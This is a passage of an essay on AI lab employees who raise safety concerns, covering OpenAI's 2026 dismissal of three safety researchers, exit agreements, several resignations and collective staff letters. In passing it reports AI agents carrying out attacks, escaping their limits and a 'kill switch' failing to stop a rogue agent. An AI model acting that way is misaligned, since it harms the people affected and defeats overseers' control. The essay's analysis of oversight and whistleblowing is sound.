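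They disagree about whether any of the three gave confidential information to an outsider, whether their outside contacts went beyond what OpenAI had authorised, and why OpenAI fired them. Greenblatt, whom METR later hired, denied giving confidential information to The Information. METR and Redwood said they took confidentiality seriously.

The researchers' account contains more checkable facts than OpenAI's, such as whether OpenAI authorised Balesni to speak to Greenblatt. But the researchers have an obvious interest in being believed, and may not know everything the investigators found. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to publish its evidence, but until it shows that evidence to someone independent, its account is mostly an assertion.

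All three had publicly criticised OpenAI or the speed of AI development before September. According to thezvi, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. This counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour, because if it fired people simply for criticism, it had had plenty of earlier chances. It does not rule out a narrower motive, such as wanting fewer safety staff to work closely with outsiders.

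### The reaction, and whether the law would help

Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Several former OpenAI employees criticised the dismissals publicly. Thezvi noted that current employees had not commented, which could mean that they were afraid, agreed with the decision or did not know the facts. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported Wang's worry that employees would now be too frightened to tell auditors what was happening.

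OpenAI continued to work with outside evaluators. Later in October it said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic had recently announced that it would give METR staff access similar to an employee's, and that its own employees should share information with them, except for categories such as model architectures.

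Korbak would have had to guess less under Anthropic's rule. But the rule excludes details of a model's architecture, which are the most relevant to his concern because the architecture may determine whether anyone can read the model's reasoning. A lab could let one or two evaluators inspect a new design on its premises but not take notes away.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. Constantin reported that they also wanted a promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They sent eleven sets of questions with a deadline of 13 November, but as minority members they cannot compel the company to answer.

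None of the three appears to have sued. California's lawsuit of 16 November concerns OpenAI's safeguards and the attacks by its agents. The attorney general had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), so his office may eventually see internal warnings that a dismissed employee could not obtain alone.

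The three would have a difficult claim under SB 53. All of them worked on safety, so they could well count as covered employees, and they raised their warnings about monitoring with executives, who are recipients the law covers. They would still have to show that they reasonably believed there was a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and that their warnings contributed to their dismissal. If OpenAI fired them only for talking to METR or Greenblatt, SB 53 would probably not protect them, because neither is on its list of recipients.

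### Testing the two theories on the case

By their own account, the researchers were not whistleblowers in De George's or Davis's sense. They raised concerns inside the firm and spoke to outsiders with its knowledge. In their letter, they revealed little about OpenAI's technology and mostly asked the company to do things it said it supported. Neither theory is needed to justify what they did, because professionals should report signs of risk under the ACM code, and OpenAI had invited METR in.

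The theories are more useful if someone at OpenAI did tell The Information about Astra's design. De George would ask whether that person had exhausted the internal channels. The Journal's account suggests those channels were still open in August, because staff were discussing a proposal with a board member and an executive. Going to a reporter then would have been hard to justify under De George's conditions, unless the source had good reason to think OpenAI would release the model before deciding. The harm was also uncertain, and Pachocki's worry about a race suggests the disclosure carried some risk.

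On Davis's account, the source had a duty to disclose only if OpenAI was actually doing something seriously wrong and the source's own work contributed to it. An engineer who helped make Astra's reasoning harder to read could easily meet the second condition. The first depends on whether making a more capable model less transparent is wrong in itself or only when a company does it without other safeguards, and experts still disagree about that.

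Korbak's work with METR suggests a clearer use for Davis's theory. Suppose a lab gave an evaluator incomplete logs and told the public that the review was thorough. The employee who handed over the logs would be helping to mislead people, so she would have a strong duty to correct the impression even if no attack followed. De George might not require her to speak, because she could not easily show that the omission would cause serious harm. Davis is more convincing here, since an external review is worth little if the employees who supply its evidence can stay silent about what is missing.

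### Two earlier dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises a later interview in which Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, gave a different account. He said he had written a memo warning that foreign spies could steal the company's models and methods, sent it to the board after a major security incident, and received an official warning for doing so.

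In the same post, Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him when it fired him that the memo was the reason he was being dismissed rather than warned. The main official reason was that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers months earlier. He maintained that it was harmless. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that July that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. If his account is accurate, OpenAI punished him for using a channel that De George would have required him to try, and for defending the secrecy it accused him of breaching.

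In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Almost nobody can prove that the dismissal was retaliation, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, and an outsider cannot rule it out either.

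### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Under at-will employment, a company that wants to punish a critic seldom needs to put its motive in writing, and it holds most of the evidence. If the critic has broken a rule, the company can truthfully cite the breach, and a court then has to decide whether the company would have dismissed her for the breach alone. AI labs have strict rules about information, but safety staff often need to discuss their work with outsiders, so a determined investigator can probably find that many of these staff have broken a rule.

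The timing of a dismissal can suggest retaliation. California presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected activity, although the employer can rebut this. But timing is weaker evidence when safety researchers raise concerns every week, because any dismissal would closely follow one.

A better test is how the company treats other people who broke the same rule. Suppose 200 employees used an unapproved messaging app for work, 20 of them were outspoken critics, and the company dismissed three people, all of them critics. If it had picked the three at random, the chance that all would be critics is (20 × 19 × 18) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198), or less than one in a thousand. The dismissals would be strong evidence of retaliation.

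Now suppose the company dismissed only people who had used the app to talk to outside researchers, and that 30 employees had done so, including the same 20 critics. The chance that three of those 30, picked at random, would all be critics rises to about 28%, which proves very little. The result depends almost entirely on which employees are comparable, and usually only the company knows that. At OpenAI, it would help to know what happened to the other employees whom security staff questioned in September.

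A dismissal can also be unfair without being retaliation. Balesni wrote on X that part of him wished his own dismissal had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India. Whistleblower laws offer little help to someone dismissed through an honest mistake, because they prohibit retaliation. Colleagues may still be frightened, since they cannot tell from outside whether the dismissal was a mistake or retaliation.

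A lab could reduce this fear without making personnel records public. Before dismissing a safety employee over her handling of information, it could show its evidence to an independent reviewer, let her respond in writing, and disclose how it had treated similar breaches. The reviewer could then tell the staff whether the evidence supported the decision. This would delay the decision by a few days, during which the lab could suspend the employee's access to sensitive systems and keep her on full pay.

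## Resigning over safety, and what it costs

Resigning ends an engineer's duty to serve her employer, but not her duty to keep its secrets. She loses her salary, the equity she has not yet earned, and whatever influence she had over the work. At OpenAI, until May 2024, she could also have lost equity she had already earned.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Equity at an AI lab usually vests in instalments over several years. Suppose an engineer has a four-year grant worth $4 million and leaves after two years. She would normally keep about $2 million of vested equity and lose the rest.

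OpenAI's documents also put vested equity at risk. A letter gave one departing employee 60 days to sign a release of claims, a promise not to sue, if she wanted to keep her vested units, OpenAI's term for equity. The blogger Hasnain reproduced the wording from the news site Vox, which had obtained the documents. Vox's reporter Kelsey Piper, quoted by Willison, wrote that the full exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

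Vox found two cases in which the documents expired after seven days rather than 60, which left little time to find a lawyer and weigh a lifelong promise against what might be millions of dollars. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Even if that is true, the clause could have kept people quiet. An engineer with $2 million vested who saw only a one in ten chance of losing it would have faced an expected loss of $200,000 by refusing to sign.

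The agreement was also hard to discover because everyone who signed had promised not to mention it, so the few who refused were best placed to describe it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 without signing and wrote online that he had given up his equity to do so. Vox cited his account when it published the terms in May. Futurism noted that OpenAI's denial seemed to contradict him, though both could be right if he believed he had lost the equity but the company had not yet cancelled it.

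### What OpenAI's executives knew and what they changed

Sam Altman apologised the day after Vox's first report. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that the provision should never have been in any document and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

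Vox then published a separation letter with the 60-day condition, signed by Kwon. It also published incorporation documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company power over vested equity. The signatures make the two men's account harder to accept, though people can sign long legal documents without reading every clause. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in a federal court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration supported a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

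Within about a week of Vox's first report, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It said it would not enforce the non-disparagement clause, which had been in use for five years without becoming public. It would also remove the clause from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from it unless the promise had been mutual. On these terms, Kokotajlo would keep the equity he thought he had lost.

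### What leaving costs now

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses, on a smaller scale. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in July 2024 that the company had included them in severance agreements for a few departing employees, had begun removing them, and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. Anthropic added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy that October. Departing staff at both companies still owe confidentiality, so those who publicly call the company reckless cannot publish test results that might prove it.

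For most engineers, the larger cost is now unvested equity. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before any of their equity vests. Her source was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned after four months. OpenAI ended its six-month wait in December 2025, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, so an engineer who leaves early now loses less there.

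Vested shares in a private company are also hard to sell. Employees usually have to wait for the company to arrange a sale to investors, and the company decides who may take part. It can therefore punish a critic by excluding her from the sale, even if she keeps her shares. Vox reported that OpenAI's old documents also gave it that power. In June 2024 OpenAI said it would treat current and former employees alike in these sales. Google and Meta have less leverage of this kind because their shares trade on the stock market.

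Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that it hoped to list as early as mid-October, at a value that could approach $2 trillion. It was still amending its filing in November. At that value, an engineer whose unvested equity amounts to one hundred-thousandth of the company would give up $20 million by leaving. In March 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $61.5 billion, the same fraction was worth about $615,000. (Both figures ignore any new shares the company issues.)

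A stock market listing would make resigning easier once staff can sell their shares. They usually have to wait some months, but after that a former employee can sell without anyone's permission, and one who has sold a few million dollars' worth can afford to lose a salary. The pressure to stay is probably greatest in the months before a listing, when the equity is worth the most on paper and the engineer cannot yet sell it.

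### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit is quick and needs nobody's agreement, while voice takes more effort and works better if managers believe the person complaining might otherwise leave.

Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which kept providing poor service while its customers switched to lorries. The state covered its losses, so managers felt little pressure from the lost business, and the customers who left first were the ones who would have complained the most. Similarly, if the most worried members of a safety team leave first, managers hear fewer objections and may conclude that the problem has gone away.

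Engineers who stay and object risk being ignored. Hirschman discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but kept their jobs. Their colleagues accepted them as the resident dissenters, which eased everyone's conscience and made their objections predictable and easy to discount. Likewise, if an engineer objects to every training run, her manager may allow ten minutes for her objection and then move on.

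Hirschman also saw that some people cannot fully leave an organisation, because they will still suffer from what it does. An engineer who resigns from a lab, for example, remains exposed to any disaster the lab causes. Hirschman thought this could make people stay far too long, because the worse they expect the outcome to be, the more strongly they feel they must stay to prevent it. His alternative was to resign and oppose the organisation from outside.

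### Complicity and replaceability

Davis's complicity argument for disclosing wrongdoing also gives an engineer a reason to leave. If she has spoken up and nothing has changed, she can stop contributing only by stopping the work. This argument is strongest for engineers who make models more capable. Safety staff can answer that their work reduces the danger, although a safety report that reassures the public about a careless company may also contribute to the wrong.

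The usual argument for staying is replaceability. If someone else would do the job anyway, much of the harm would happen without you. The philosopher William MacAskill used a version of this argument in 2014 to defend taking a well-paid job in a morally controversial industry in order to give the money away. The argument is stronger for a safety-minded engineer, because her replacement might be less careful.

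Bernard Williams published the classic hard case in 1973. George, a chemist with a family to support, can take a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes the work, but if he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and push the research faster. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their overall results, would probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this left out the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do.

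An engineer who agrees with Williams can decide without knowing who would replace her. If the work is seriously wrong, she should stop doing it. An engineer who cares only about the outcome has to estimate what her replacement would do, and her estimate is hardly neutral, because believing that a worse person would take the job gives her a reason to stay and keep her salary and shares.

Labs also can't replace engineers who leave as fully as the argument assumes. Skilled people are scarce, so a lab that loses ten engineers may find only seven as good, and the work slows down. Companies can use the same argument. A lab that thinks its rivals are less careful can use it to justify almost any amount of racing, and each rival can do the same.

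### Blocking three risky decisions in ten

Suppose a cautious engineer blocks three of every ten risky decisions that come to her, and her replacement would block one. If she resigns and the lab replaces her, two more of every ten go ahead, or three more if the lab abolishes her post.

Leaving could still be the better choice if it changes policy. Suppose her resignation has probability *p* of persuading the lab to adopt a rule that blocks five in ten, whoever holds the job. The expected number blocked after she leaves is 5*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. That is more than the three she would block by staying only if *p* is above one half, and few people could honestly expect odds that good.

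Resigning can make sense at much lower odds of getting the rule if the rule would cover other teams' decisions as well as her own. Say the lab makes 100 risky decisions a year across all its teams and blocks 10 of them, and the new rule would raise that to 20. Then a 20% chance of getting the rule adds two blocked decisions on average, which makes up for the two lost by her leaving. This favours resignation by people whose departure would be noticed across the company or outside it.

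She might also slow the lab down by leaving, particularly if she is unusually good at making models more capable. If she stays, seven of the ten risky decisions go ahead. Her replacement would let nine-tenths through, so her leaving would reduce the number that go ahead only if the lab then faced fewer than eight risky decisions instead of ten (0.9 × 7.8 ≈ 7). Losing one engineer rarely slows a large lab that much.

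Nobody knows any of these numbers. The engineer can count the decisions she objected to that did not go ahead, but she cannot tell how many were truly dangerous or which ones her manager would have dropped anyway. She has probably not met her replacement, so she has little basis for guessing how many dangerous decisions that person would stop. Her own rate of stopping them may fall as she gets used to the risks or her colleagues tire of her objections. The chance that a resignation changes policy matters most, and only a handful of public cases are available to estimate it.

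### Jan Leike and the departures of 2024

Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team. He wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. Greg Brockman, the president, replied on behalf of himself and Altman that OpenAI had helped raise awareness of the risks and that there was no proven playbook for developing this technology.

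OpenAI then disbanded the team, so in terms of the example, it abolished the post instead of filling it. Later that month, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee of its board. The timing suggests the departures may have played some part, but OpenAI was also preparing to train a new model, and Altman was one of the committee's first members. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May, so if his caution makes a difference wherever he works, a competitor gained some of what OpenAI lost.

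Others also left OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. He said only about 16 were left by August 2024. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. OpenAI repeated its response to the June open letter, saying it was proud of its safety record.

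The count comes from one former employee, who had left four months earlier and had strong views about the company. He accepted that he could not speak for everyone's reasons. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder on Goldman's list of departures, had said publicly that a lack of support for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems follow human intentions, was not his reason for leaving. He said he wanted to concentrate on that research at Anthropic. Goldman also reported that some of the remaining staff had moved to other teams where they could continue similar safety projects.

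Losing nearly half of a specialised group in a few months would make it harder for those who stayed to win an argument, whatever their colleagues' reasons for leaving. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, resigned after more than six years. OpenAI disbanded his team too, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*.

Kokotajlo regretted not leaving earlier, but he did not regret joining, and thought he had probably made a positive difference. His departure has the clearest traceable effect of those described here, because it helped end the exit agreements. That changed how OpenAI treats people who leave, but it is much harder to find a 2024 resignation that changed how OpenAI trained or released a model.

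### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, spent three years on pretraining research. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to RMF24's Polish report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. In early September he resigned and announced that he was leaving the industry.

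He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the risks but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would behave responsibly. He also addressed replaceability, asking other lab researchers whether they should keep working and tell themselves that it was happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published the thread in Turkish.

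Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about what the pressure would lead it to do later. His resignation is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing at Anthropic, and he would probably have had no duty to leave under Davis's theory, which requires actual wrongdoing. It is better evidence of his sincerity, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He still had a financial interest through his equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised both companies.

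An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and built models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He later clarified that present models posed little risk of this kind. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

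Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree closely about the danger, yet one left and the other stayed. They more likely disagree about what would happen without them, or about how much that should matter.

One easily traced effect of Coxon's resignation was that Hubinger and Marks publicly confirmed what he had written. In Hirschman's terms, his exit prompted two people inside the firm to use their voice. According to Mills, Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days.

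Its effect on policy is much less clear. Later that week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the industry slow frontier development, and Altman agreed. But OpenAI's chief scientist had called for a coordinated slowdown just before Coxon resigned, and OpenAI had already paused some training in August. Coxon may have hastened a change that was already under way, but no public evidence shows that he caused it.

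### David Robinson

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

He explained his reasons in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He argued that this approach starts from optimism about solving problems as they arise, and that models that may soon surpass human abilities need the redundancy of a nuclear plant or an airliner. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reported that he pointed to the Hugging Face attack and to a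 more recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

Robinson wanted labs to rely more on safety experts from other fields. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he also wanted new science to show that models will behave safely when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before anyone builds significantly more capable systems.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company made sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. OpenAI had done both that autumn. The reply only partly answers Robinson, though, because he was criticising what happens before an incident, and the company's broadest pause came after its agents had escaped their limits.

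He had considered the case for staying. In a post the month before he left, quoted in Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*, he wrote that things at OpenAI were changing significantly by the day, but that he did not know whether they were changing fast enough. Tom's Hardware reported that he felt he ought to have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, but found this nearly impossible at the speed OpenAI was moving. Objecting from inside, which Hirschman calls voice, takes time, and a company that goes straight from one launch to the next may not leave enough of it between decisions.

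OpenAI told Mint that it was working more with external evaluators and improving its monitoring. Those efforts began before Robinson left, so his resignation did not prompt them. His departure may even have left the public worse off, because a safety report depends on someone inside the company being willing to insist on including an awkward paragraph, and readers cannot tell whether his successor will.

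### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives the most detailed argument of the four. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He quit around the end of August 2026, published the letter on 26 November, and updated it on 1 December.

He left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better. He thinks the company sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself, by helping Chinese developers who trained their models on its outputs, and by pressuring OpenAI and Google. He also thinks its suspicion of competitors and of China has made cooperation harder.

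Zarkesh traces this to Anthropic's founding idea. If the company is more responsible than its rivals, altruistic employees have a strong reason to keep it ahead and can more easily justify compromises that help it stay there. One of his examples is the removal of its commitment to pause. Anthropic also has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals, because doing so strengthens its case for racing.

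Suppose Anthropic would block 30 of every hundred risky decisions and assumes that a rival in its place would block 10. By that estimate, staying ahead prevents 20. If the rival would actually block 25, staying ahead prevents only five, which might not justify speeding up the race. The case for staying ahead therefore depends on how many risky decisions competitors would block, a number the company has a strong incentive to underestimate. Kokotajlo had made a similar point to Goldman about labs in general, saying that their incentives favour the belief that it is good for them to win.

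Zarkesh says he found it unsettling to consider that work he was proud of might have done harm, and admits that he recognised his own motivated reasoning only after leaving. People who leave may also be biased, since someone who has given up a job at a fast-growing company may want to believe that leaving was right.

Anthropic defended dropping the pause commitment by arguing that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. That is the closest thing to its side of the argument. Zarkesh accepts some of this. He credits Anthropic with publishing valuable research, supporting regulation, bringing in external evaluators, delaying a large pretraining run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Several of these steps came around or after his departure, so colleagues who stayed may deserve part of the credit.

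In his letter, he asks Anthropic to trust its competitors more in negotiations over slowing down. He praises OpenAI for publishing figures on how well its models predict text, which labs usually guard closely, but grants that OpenAI may prefer a measure that suits its competitive position. It is too early to tell whether the letter has had any effect.

### The people who stay or leave quietly

These four resignations are a poor sample of what worried engineers do. Outsiders cannot count the engineers who stay, whether they quietly persuade a manager to delay a run or spend years persuading nobody. Public cases therefore cannot show, even roughly, whether staying works better than leaving. Zarkesh observes that few people leave Anthropic. Its staff may trust the company, think a worse lab would win without them, or be waiting for their shares to vest.

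Many who do leave say little about why. When Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, he wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most but gave no specifics, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI without a public letter and put his criticism in an internal message. Others may have left for more money or a shorter commute, so a list of names doesn't show who left out of fear.

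The exit agreements make OpenAI's earlier history especially hard to interpret. Until May 2024, a former employee who had signed one could not criticise the company without risking her equity, so her silence is almost no evidence of what she thought. The number of public warnings has grown since then, probably partly because the danger is greater and partly because people who leave OpenAI can now speak without risking their equity.

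## Acting together: open letters, refusals to work and unions

A large lab can usually absorb the loss of one engineer, but it has much more trouble when several people with the same scarce skill refuse the same work at once. An engineer who is considering such a refusal has to guess how many of her colleagues will join.

### Five engineers out of twenty

Suppose a lab has twenty specialists who can carry out a certain kind of training run, and it needs sixteen of them to stay on schedule. If five refuse, the run has to wait. All twenty think the run is unsafe. Each would refuse to work on it if she were sure that at least four others would too, but none would refuse alone, because the run would go ahead without her and she might lose her job.

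This situation, which economists call an assurance problem, has two stable outcomes. Either all twenty engineers refuse and stay out because they can see the others doing the same, or none refuses because nobody wants to be first. The engineers think the run is equally dangerous in both cases, and only their expectations of one another differ.

Small changes in those expectations can have large effects. Suppose an engineer thinks each of her nineteen colleagues has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the rest. The chance that at least four of them refuse is then about 11%. If she raises her estimate for each colleague to 20%, that chance rises to 54%, and at 30% it is 87%. If she wants to be 80% sure that at least four colleagues will refuse before she risks her job, she would refuse only in the last case.

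A professional code can give engineers some of this assurance in advance, which is roughly what Davis meant by calling it an agreement among engineers. A union can count its supporters in a ballot and negotiate for people who don't want their managers to know their names. An open letter is quicker than either, but it shows only that people will sign a letter. The twenty engineers could also give conditional pledges to someone they trust, who would reveal the names only once five people had signed. Signing would then carry little risk, though some signers might still back out when a manager spoke to them alone.

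Real teams are less uniform. The sociologist Mark Granovetter pointed out in 1978 that people differ in how many others must act before they will. If one engineer would refuse alone, a second would refuse once one person had, a third once two had, and so on, the refusal would spread to all twenty. But if the second engineer waited for two others instead, the first would refuse alone and nobody would follow. An employer can therefore prevent a collective refusal, intentionally or not, by discouraging very few people.

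OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 also mattered to other staff. One of the three, Jasmine Wang, wrote that others could be next unless employees took a stand, Engadget reported. OpenAI denied retaliating and said it tolerated "good-faith mistakes", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. But Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons to deny it, so the denial gives the remaining staff little assurance.

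### Hiring markets, layoffs and automation

The number of engineers who must refuse depends on how many the lab needs. If AI models did a quarter of the specialists' work, the lab would need twelve people instead of sixteen, and nine would have to refuse before the run was delayed. An engineer who gave each colleague a 30% chance of refusing would then put her chance of getting the eight others she needed at 18%, down from 87%.

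Layoffs make replacements easier to find and engineers more afraid of losing their jobs, but they also give staff a reason to organise. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports growing interest in unions at Meta, Google and Microsoft amid layoffs and closer surveillance of workers. But only 3.7% of American workers in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% in other jobs. Steinhorn attributes this partly to high pay and stock options.

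Steinhorn found more confidence at Google DeepMind's London office, where there have been no layoffs in years and the company worries about losing people. The technology also changes so quickly that a new recruit may still be learning one model when the next replaces it. Organisers have an interest in believing that their bargaining position is strong, but the employees who spoke to her did not expect it to stay strong. They wanted a union before the company could claim that AI had made researchers replaceable.

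### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

In early 2018, nine Google cloud engineers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have helped the company win military contracts involving sensitive information. OnLabor's *Organizing for Morality in High Tech Part One* traces larger protests to this refusal. The protesters' main target became Project Maven, Google's contract to supply the US Department of Defense with AI for analysing drone footage.

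Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, according to Changfong-Hagen (2021) in the *Columbia Human Rights Law Review*. They asked Google to cancel the project and promise never to build warfare technology. Several people resigned. The signers were a small share of Google's workforce, but they included people its competitors wanted to hire, and Maven brought in little money by Google's standards.

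In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Within months, the employees had won most of what they had asked for.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025, after six years and eight months. Its executives argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies should work with governments to support national security. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*.

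Maven continued with other contractors. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* says the US military has reportedly used it to select targets in the Iran war. The staff had stopped Google from doing the work for several years, but the military could turn to other companies, much as an employer can replace an engineer who refuses.

A later protest at Google failed to end the contract it opposed. In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at the company's New York and Sunnyvale offices against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Google fired about 28 people that week, and the workers' group put the eventual total at around 50. Google said that everyone it dismissed had been directly involved in disrupting its offices, but some of them denied this, according to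 HR NEWS, in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

Rival companies were less eager to hire the 2024 protesters than the AI researchers of 2018, since technology companies had by then laid off tens of thousands of people. There were also far fewer protesters in 2024, they occupied offices instead of signing a letter, and the contract was worth much more. Any of these differences could explain the result.

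### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI's staff directed the industry's most powerful collective threat at the company's own board. On 17 November 2023 the directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. OpenAI's unusual structure gave the board this power so that it could put the company's mission of benefiting humanity ahead of investors' interests.

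Within three days of Sam Altman's removal, more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had offered Altman a job and assured them that it had places for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman, also signed.

This solved the assurance problem almost completely. Over 90% of the staff signed, so no signatory had to fear being alone, and Microsoft's offer meant none risked unemployment. By the end, the pressure was probably to sign, because a missing name was easier to notice than a signature. The board faced the loss of nearly everyone who could build or run the company's models. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

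Employees had several reasons to sign. Many trusted Altman and thought the board had explained itself badly. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares, which the crisis put in doubt. The sale valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. In March 2024 a law firm concluded after a review that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

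The letter showed that staff could overrule the people formally responsible for the company's mission. It also had the most lasting result of the collective actions described here, since Altman still ran OpenAI three years later. Engineers can use their power to act together to protect their employer, their friends or their shares, as well as the public.

### The staff letters in the Pentagon dispute

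Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models without restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon ordered the armed forces and their contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with a joint letter asking their companies to keep to the same limits. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signers thought officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote. This is the assurance problem at the level of companies. Google might refuse if it knew OpenAI would too, but a company that refuses alone may lose the contract to its rival.

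Nearly 1,000 people signed the letter, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. Executives could learn from the signatures what their staff wanted, but Google's executives could not learn what OpenAI's would do. The signers also did not commit to stopping work if their companies accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Both companies accepted. When Google's deal became known, more than 600 Google employees signed another letter against it, but this did not stop the deal either. Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* describes reported terms that rule out domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The staff may have helped get these limits into the terms. But the companies reportedly cannot veto the government's decisions, so they have little means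 of enforcing the limits.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

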